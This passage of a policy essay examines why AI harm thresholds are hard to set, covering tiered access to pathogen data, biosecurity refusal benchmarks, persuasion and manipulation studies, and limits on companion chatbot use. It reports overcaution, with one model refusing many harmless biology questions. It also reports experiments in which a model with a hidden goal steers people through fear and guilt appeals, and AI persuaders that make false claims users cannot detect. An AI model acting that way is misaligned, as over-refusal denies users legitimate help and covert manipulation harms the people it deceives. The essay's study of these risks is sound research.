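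Governments could instead lift restrictions automatically as soon as a health authority reported an unexplained cluster of cases, then have a panel decide whether to restore them. This would be quick, but every false alarm might release sensitive data permanently. In a real pandemic, the exemption would permanently release even more, including the most detailed data about a virus already known to spread worldwide. That may well be worth it for the sake of vaccines, but it limits how much the tiers can protect.

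### Classifying data and deciding who classifies it

A study's lead scientist would choose a tier before collecting any data, and a committee would review the choice by a guaranteed deadline. Choosing a tier is difficult because the tiers depend on what the data is "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older American rules on dangerous research for using the same phrase, which they consider too vague for scientists to apply consistently.

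Suppose a laboratory studies why a vaccine protects less well against a new variant. The study's purpose is protective, but a model could learn about immune evasion from its measurements, so they would probably be BDL-3. If the variant turned out to evade immunity better than known natural strains, the study might produce BDL-4 data. The scientists could not have known this when they chose the tier, so the rules would need a way to reclassify data before publication.

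Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent Pathogen Data Board to replace the broad wording with objective rules, based on criteria such as the family of virus and the properties an experiment measures. Scientists could apply such rules more easily, but the rules would only approximate what a model might learn. A list of virus families would miss harmless-looking data that proved very informative, and it would restrict some data that taught a model nothing useful. Bloomfield and colleagues discussed this tension between classifying data by capability and by pathogen in an interview with Lawfare. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, supports tiered access to data but says it is an open question whether controls on human pathogens alone would be broad enough.

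The Board would include experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Bloomfield and colleagues want it to be separate from the NIH because an agency that pays for research may not judge its risks objectively. Scientists could appeal to another independent body. The rules would also cover companies, unlike many earlier American rules on research. If Congress is slow to act, Bloomfield and colleagues would have the NIH write the first version of the rules, despite their doubts about its neutrality.

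Rules in one country would also do little if laboratories elsewhere published the same measurements openly. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. A badly run system may hurt poorer countries most, since their scientists might struggle to prove their credentials or pay for secure computing. To reduce the cost, Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared research environment that small laboratories could use.

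### Restricting the tools instead

In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose controlling access to the finished model. They set four risk levels, with stricter checks for people who want to download the whole model than for people who use it through an API.

| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
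|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether proteins interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes, not validated in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | The same, with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | A model trained on high-risk pathogens and validated with new functional data | The same, with a specific project | The same, with a reason for access |

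At level 2, a developer might check an email address and an institutional affiliation. At level 4, it might ask for grant documents or contact a colleague who knows about the project. Like Bloomfield and colleagues, Carter and Butchello set no numerical limit. A developer considers how someone might misuse the tool, then looks for factors that raise the risk, such as new experimental data, the ability to produce unfamiliar designs, or usefulness across many organisms.

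Companies already tier access to some biological models. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, through an online interface, but gives the weights only to academic and other non-commercial users. Evo 2 is more open than the framework seems to allow. It resembles the framework's example of a level 2 tool, which only identifiable, legitimate users should be able to download, but Arc Institute reports more than 100,000 downloads from one public site alone.

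Unlike restricting new data, restricting tools can cover a dangerous model trained entirely on public data. But the protection ends if the model's weights leak, and it doesn't stop a capable group from training its own model. Restricting data could make that harder. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an earlier post by the same University of Virginia academic, therefore treats the two schemes as complementary layers.

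Neither would stop a government that could run its own experiments. In a report summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, RAND Corporation researchers conclude that limits on access may stop individuals with few resources, but well-resourced groups can get around them. The researchers propose adding systems that detect misuse and measures that deter states.

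The blogger worries most that the tool framework could hurt academic careers. Universities reward scientists for publishing code and weights openly, and most promotion committees would not give the same credit for a model behind an access check. A laboratory would also have to keep the service running for years. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer free or cheap hosting to developers who manage access properly, which would help with the cost but would not help scientists get promoted.

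### Proposals without adoption

No government or research funder appears to have adopted either scheme. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, says in its undated appeal *Build biological data access controls* that nobody is doing the experiments to confirm that data controls would work, or building the institutions to run the controls.

In May 2026, *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) outlined a managed access system for American biological data, including data on pathogens. In August, the Harvard report *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) made recommendations on biological data and biological AI tools.

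American policymakers are also under pressure to make biological data easier to use. In *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology urges Congress to create a single point of entry to high-quality biological data and to set standards that make the data ready for AI. This need not conflict with access tiers. Bloomfield and colleagues expect their scheme to make data more standardised, and *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* presents secure, tiered platforms as useful for both research and security. The tiers would have to be in place when such a platform opened, because its operators could not recall data they had already released.

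## Harms that depend on context and resist a numerical limit

The biosecurity tiers have no numbers partly because nobody has run the experiments that would supply them. For some harms, more experiments might not produce a usable limit. There are four different reasons for this:

- The same output helps one user and arms another.
- Effects too small to notice in one person add up across millions.
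- People disagree about what counts as harm.
- The same behaviour has different effects in different settings.

### One answer for a researcher and an attacker

A virologist and a would-be attacker might both ask how to measure the amount of virus in a sample. The correct answer is the same for both, so no one can distinguish the harmless case from the dangerous one by measuring the text.

SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark deals with context-dependent harms by sorting questions by who may receive an answer. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts and approved each by consensus after three rounds of review (Marshall, Medeiros et al., *BioTIER*, 2026).

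| Set | Prompts | Who should get an answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | No general user | Getting past the safety screening of DNA orders |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Verified researchers | General methods for engineering viruses |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone | Ordinary biology, and common knowledge about risky subjects |

Marshall and colleagues put every prompt to 52 models ten times, as a member of the public would. A model should therefore have refused the first two sets of prompts and answered the third, which contained harmless questions. Refusal rates on the 398 restricted prompts ranged from 5.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also refused harmless questions most often, answering 76.3 percent of them, while most models answered more than 98 percent.

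The right score for a model depends on who is using it. Refusing all 398 restricted prompts would be correct for members of the public, but wrong for a verified researcher on 149 of them, or 37 percent.

A model can look for clues in how a user describes the purpose of a request. *RefusalBench* (2026) includes 15 prompts that any model should refuse. They are based on the same kind of database records as the benchmark's prompts about legitimate research, but differ in having no defensive, diagnostic or therapeutic purpose. An attacker can easily fake such a purpose, though, by adding a sentence about vaccines. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents have the harder skill of noticing a hazard concealed in a research task.

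### OpenAI's persuasion threshold

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework had a threshold for persuasion. A model would reach the Critical level, according to the definition Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025 because persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria. The company added that it already prohibited and monitored for political manipulation, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

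Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI would no longer test models for persuasion before release. They quote an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI who considered this reasonable because the danger is hard to test for in advance and more ambiguous than help with a weapon.

Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several think tanks, replied that the decision "ignores context". She thought persuasion might be especially dangerous in authoritarian states, and to children and people who know little about AI. Her concern is a good reason to keep studying persuasion, but it also counts against a single threshold, since a level that is safe for most adults could be too high for a child.

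Mowshowitz objected to OpenAI's rule that a harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. A society can usually correct a mistake once people notice it, but a sufficiently persuasive AI could convince them there was nothing to correct. His argument is strongest for models far more persuasive than today's.

OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework covers manipulation again, but without tiers. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the framework's other three categories, but calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It believes monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing for it beforehand.

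### Measuring persuasion

Researchers can measure persuasion before a model's release, though doing so takes many participants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

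The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for everyone except the random members of the public. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
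| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the coached debaters with AI in the same experiment. In that comparison, AI led by 6.0 points before coaching. Coaching included practice against the AI and a tool that suggested what the AI would have written, but the debaters' own improvement was not statistically significant.

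AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The AI wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A developer could therefore make a chatbot less persuasive by limiting the length and speed of its messages without changing the model, and a test of the model alone would miss the difference.

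In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

None of this comes close to OpenAI's old Critical level. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, which is a lot but not "almost anyone". AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the policy experiments again after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable.

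### Small effects on many people

The fading gives some support to OpenAI's view that harm from persuasion is reversible. But a small effect can decide an election, and the result stands even if voters later change their minds.

Suppose 10 million people discuss a referendum with a chatbot, and it changes the vote of one in 200 from no to yes. That is 50,000 votes, which moves the margin by 100,000. If only 10,000 people had used the chatbot, the same model would have changed 50 votes. The effect per person is the same in both cases, so a threshold on persuasiveness can't separate them.

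Testers would probably miss a change of half a percentage point in a nearly even vote. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, they would need about 157,000 people in each of two groups.

A developer could try to estimate total harm by multiplying the effect by the number of conversations, as Anterola and colleagues multiplied harm by exposure under each release condition. But it would have to guess how many people will discuss the referendum and whether both campaigns will use the same model, in which case the effects might partly cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues note that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is. The most important number may therefore be how many people the model reaches, which a test before release can't measure.

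### The same model in different settings

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, under which a model crosses the threshold if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". Google DeepMind doesn't put a number on "substantially", and in March 2026 it called the threshold exploratory (Google DeepMind, 2026). Manipulation remained a misuse category in the April update of its framework, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

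The reference to contexts is sensible, because researchers at the company found that contexts matter. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants made choices about public policy, investments or nutritional supplements. Some read one-sided information cards, while others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of steering their choice. In one version, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

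On public policy, both versions of the model were more effective than the cards at changing beliefs and getting people to sign a petition. On investments, the version told to manipulate was better than the other version at strengthening a preference people already had. On supplements, the version not told to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening an existing preference. A limit based on the policy results could be too strict for one subject and too lax for another.

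Counting manipulative techniques would not solve the problem. In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained at least one such technique when the researchers had asked for them, compared with 8.8 percent when they had not. Yet the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions in how often people changed their beliefs or signed the petition. Similarly, the amount of harmful data did not by itself determine the effect in the experiment on unsafe training images, where the data made a difference only with adversarial prompts.

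Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. This is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because the tests compared how often people changed their views or took an action, without subtracting the effect of the cards in each country. People in one country may be more willing to sign petitions.

Testing every setting separately would be expensive. Akbulut and colleagues needed about 1,100 people for each combination of subject and country. Testing ten subjects in twenty countries would take more than 220,000 people, and the developer would need to repeat the work for each new model.

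### Disagreement about what counts as harm

Even with perfect measurements, people would disagree about which effects to count. Akbulut and colleagues consider manipulation harmful in itself because it bypasses a person's ability to reason. They contrast this view with the European Union's AI Act, which bans manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are likely to.

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a smoker that a free course on quitting has only two places left, and he signs up and quits. He has been harmed under the first definition but probably not under the second. Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment raises the same question, because it measures how well AI gets people to give money, and many readers will think the money went to a good cause.

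Marshall and colleagues' results suggest that developers disagree about biology too. Of the 398 prompts that the experts wanted models to refuse for ordinary users, only 10 drew a refusal from every model in at least seven of ten attempts. The three AI graders agreed about 96 percent of the time on whether a model had answered, so unclear grading can't explain much of this. Some developers may have thought the questions harmless, but others may just have weak safeguards.

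A developer can respond to this disagreement by stating whose definition it uses. More data won't settle the disagreement, because it is about values.

### Minutes with a chatbot

Time is an appealing measure of harm from companion chatbots because companies can easily record it. California's SB 243 requires operators, at least every three hours during a continuing conversation, to remind users they know to be minors to take a break. The draft rules on human-like AI that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 set a reminder at two hours of continuous use. Both rules base their thresholds on time, which may not be the right measure.

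*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports the most relevant experiment. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants decided how much longer to talk.

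People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end of the month, socialised less, depended more on the chatbot emotionally and reported more problematic use. These patterns held after Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's scores at the start. But because people chose how long to use the chatbot, the results don't show that the extra time caused the harm. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more.

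The random assignment supports firmer conclusions about what makes people talk longer. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. A developer's design choices can therefore increase use.

The effects of the assigned conditions on wellbeing are less clear. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that people with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those with text, though the advantage shrank or disappeared with heavy use. But the voices changed how long people talked, and adjusting for something the treatment has altered removes part of the protection that random assignment gives. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

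The content of the conversations also seemed to matter. After the same adjustment for time, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than people in open-ended conversations. If this is right, the effect of a minute of conversation varies, and a kind of conversation that is worse for one harm can be better for another.

The trial does not directly support a limit of two or three hours, because participants averaged only 5.32 minutes a day and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. To derive a limit, researchers would have to assign people different amounts of use, such as none, 20 minutes and an hour, and stop if participants began to suffer.

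A break reminder may still be worthwhile because it is a small burden and interrupts people who have lost track of time. It would do less for a teenager who has six intense half-hour conversations a day. SB 243 also requires operators to have a protocol for suicidal content, including referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. That duty depends on what a user writes, so it can apply in the first minute.

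### Giving access to some users

When the danger depends on who receives an answer, checking users is the most direct remedy. A developer using BioTIER's categories could let its model answer the 149 research prompts only for verified scientists.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) would extend the idea to all AI systems. Anyone could use and download limited systems for learning. Researchers and businesses could use more capable ones, with registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable systems, and nobody could download them freely. Independent bodies would define the tiers so that companies would not have to grade themselves.

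This approach still needs thresholds, because somebody has to decide which scores put a system in the top tier. Toh and Jain assign each system to the highest tier indicated by any of four measures, and their measure of capability relies on training compute, benchmarks and tests for dangerous abilities.

Access checks also offer little protection if an attacker can use another model. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 restricted prompts. Marshall and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct, so an attacker might get bad advice. But SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that models with published weights are only about four months behind the best closed ones.

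Vetting users is less helpful for persuasion. A political party or an advertising agency would pass most identity checks, and those checks do not cover the people it wants to influence.

### Written criteria and monitoring

Another option is to describe the dangerous case in words. RefusalBench chose its 15 prompts using five criteria: a high-risk source, an explicit aim of increasing harm, a request for usable output, no protective purpose, and enough detail for independent reviewers to agree that a model should refuse. None of these criteria is numerical, but two people can apply them and compare their answers, with much more guidance than Google DeepMind's term "substantially" provides.

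Written criteria are easiest to apply when the danger is visible in a single request, but an influence campaign may consist of a million polite conversations, each of which would meet the criteria. A developer that monitors its service can look for signs of a campaign, such as hundreds of new accounts arguing for the same candidate. No test before release could reveal the campaign, which is the best argument for OpenAI's preference for monitoring.

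Monitoring begins only after people have started to use the model, and it can't cover downloaded copies. Developers also can't rely on complaints to identify false claims. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, whether participants felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). A developer would have to check the claims itself and decide how many false ones justify closing an account. That number is also a threshold, but the developer can adjust it as it learns more.

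### Safety cases

In a safety case, a developer argues step by step, citing its evidence, that people can use a system safely enough for a stated purpose. Google DeepMind requires one before general release, and a company governance body must approve it, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework similarly requires the company to record why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold.

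Those conditions are especially useful for harms that depend on context. Suppose a developer argues that its chatbot is safe to release during an election because it only replies to people who contact it, limits the length of political messages and checks for coordinated accounts. The argument would no longer hold if the developer let the chatbot message people first. The chatbot's persuasion score would stay the same, but a safety case could require the developer to stop and reconsider.

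A safety case has the same weakness as Anthropic's promise of a "strong argument" in that someone has to judge it, and its flaws are easier to explain away than a failed test. Safety cases would be more credible if an independent body reviewed them and developers published them, including the conditions that would invalidate them.

### Keeping numbers as one input

Numbers can reveal changes that a written argument would miss. Marshall and colleagues retested four models only weeks after their first runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the restricted prompts had risen from 45.5 to 73.5 percent, while GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2 to 52.3 percent and Grok 4.20's from 80.2 to 68.0 percent. Claude Opus 4.8's stayed about the same. A safety case that relied on GPT-5.5's refusals in May would have been out of date by July, and its readers could not have known without the new score.

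A refusal rate on restricted prompts is often more useful when paired with an answer rate on harmless ones. A model that refused every question would score 100 percent on the restricted prompts, and only its score of zero on the harmless ones would show that it was useless. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam, a language model, refused 62.9 percent of catastrophic prompts and 67.3 percent of dual-use research prompts, and answered 97.2 percent of harmless prompts. It explains that the benchmark measures refusal under a specified policy for general users.

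The separate figures are more informative than the combined refusal rate of about 65 percent. They show that Beam was slightly more likely to refuse questions that some researchers should be able to ask than questions it shouldn't answer for any general user. If its developers wanted to open the research questions to vetted scientists, these figures would show them that the model's refusals don't yet follow that distinction.

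For persuasion, a number could determine when a developer has to look more closely. If a model out-persuades trained debaters, for example, the developer might have to produce a safety case before releasing it. Nobody would need to show that persuasion becomes harmful at that exact score. The developer would include the results of the debater trial in its evidence and explain who will use the model, how many people the model will reach, and how the developer will respond if a campaign misuses it.
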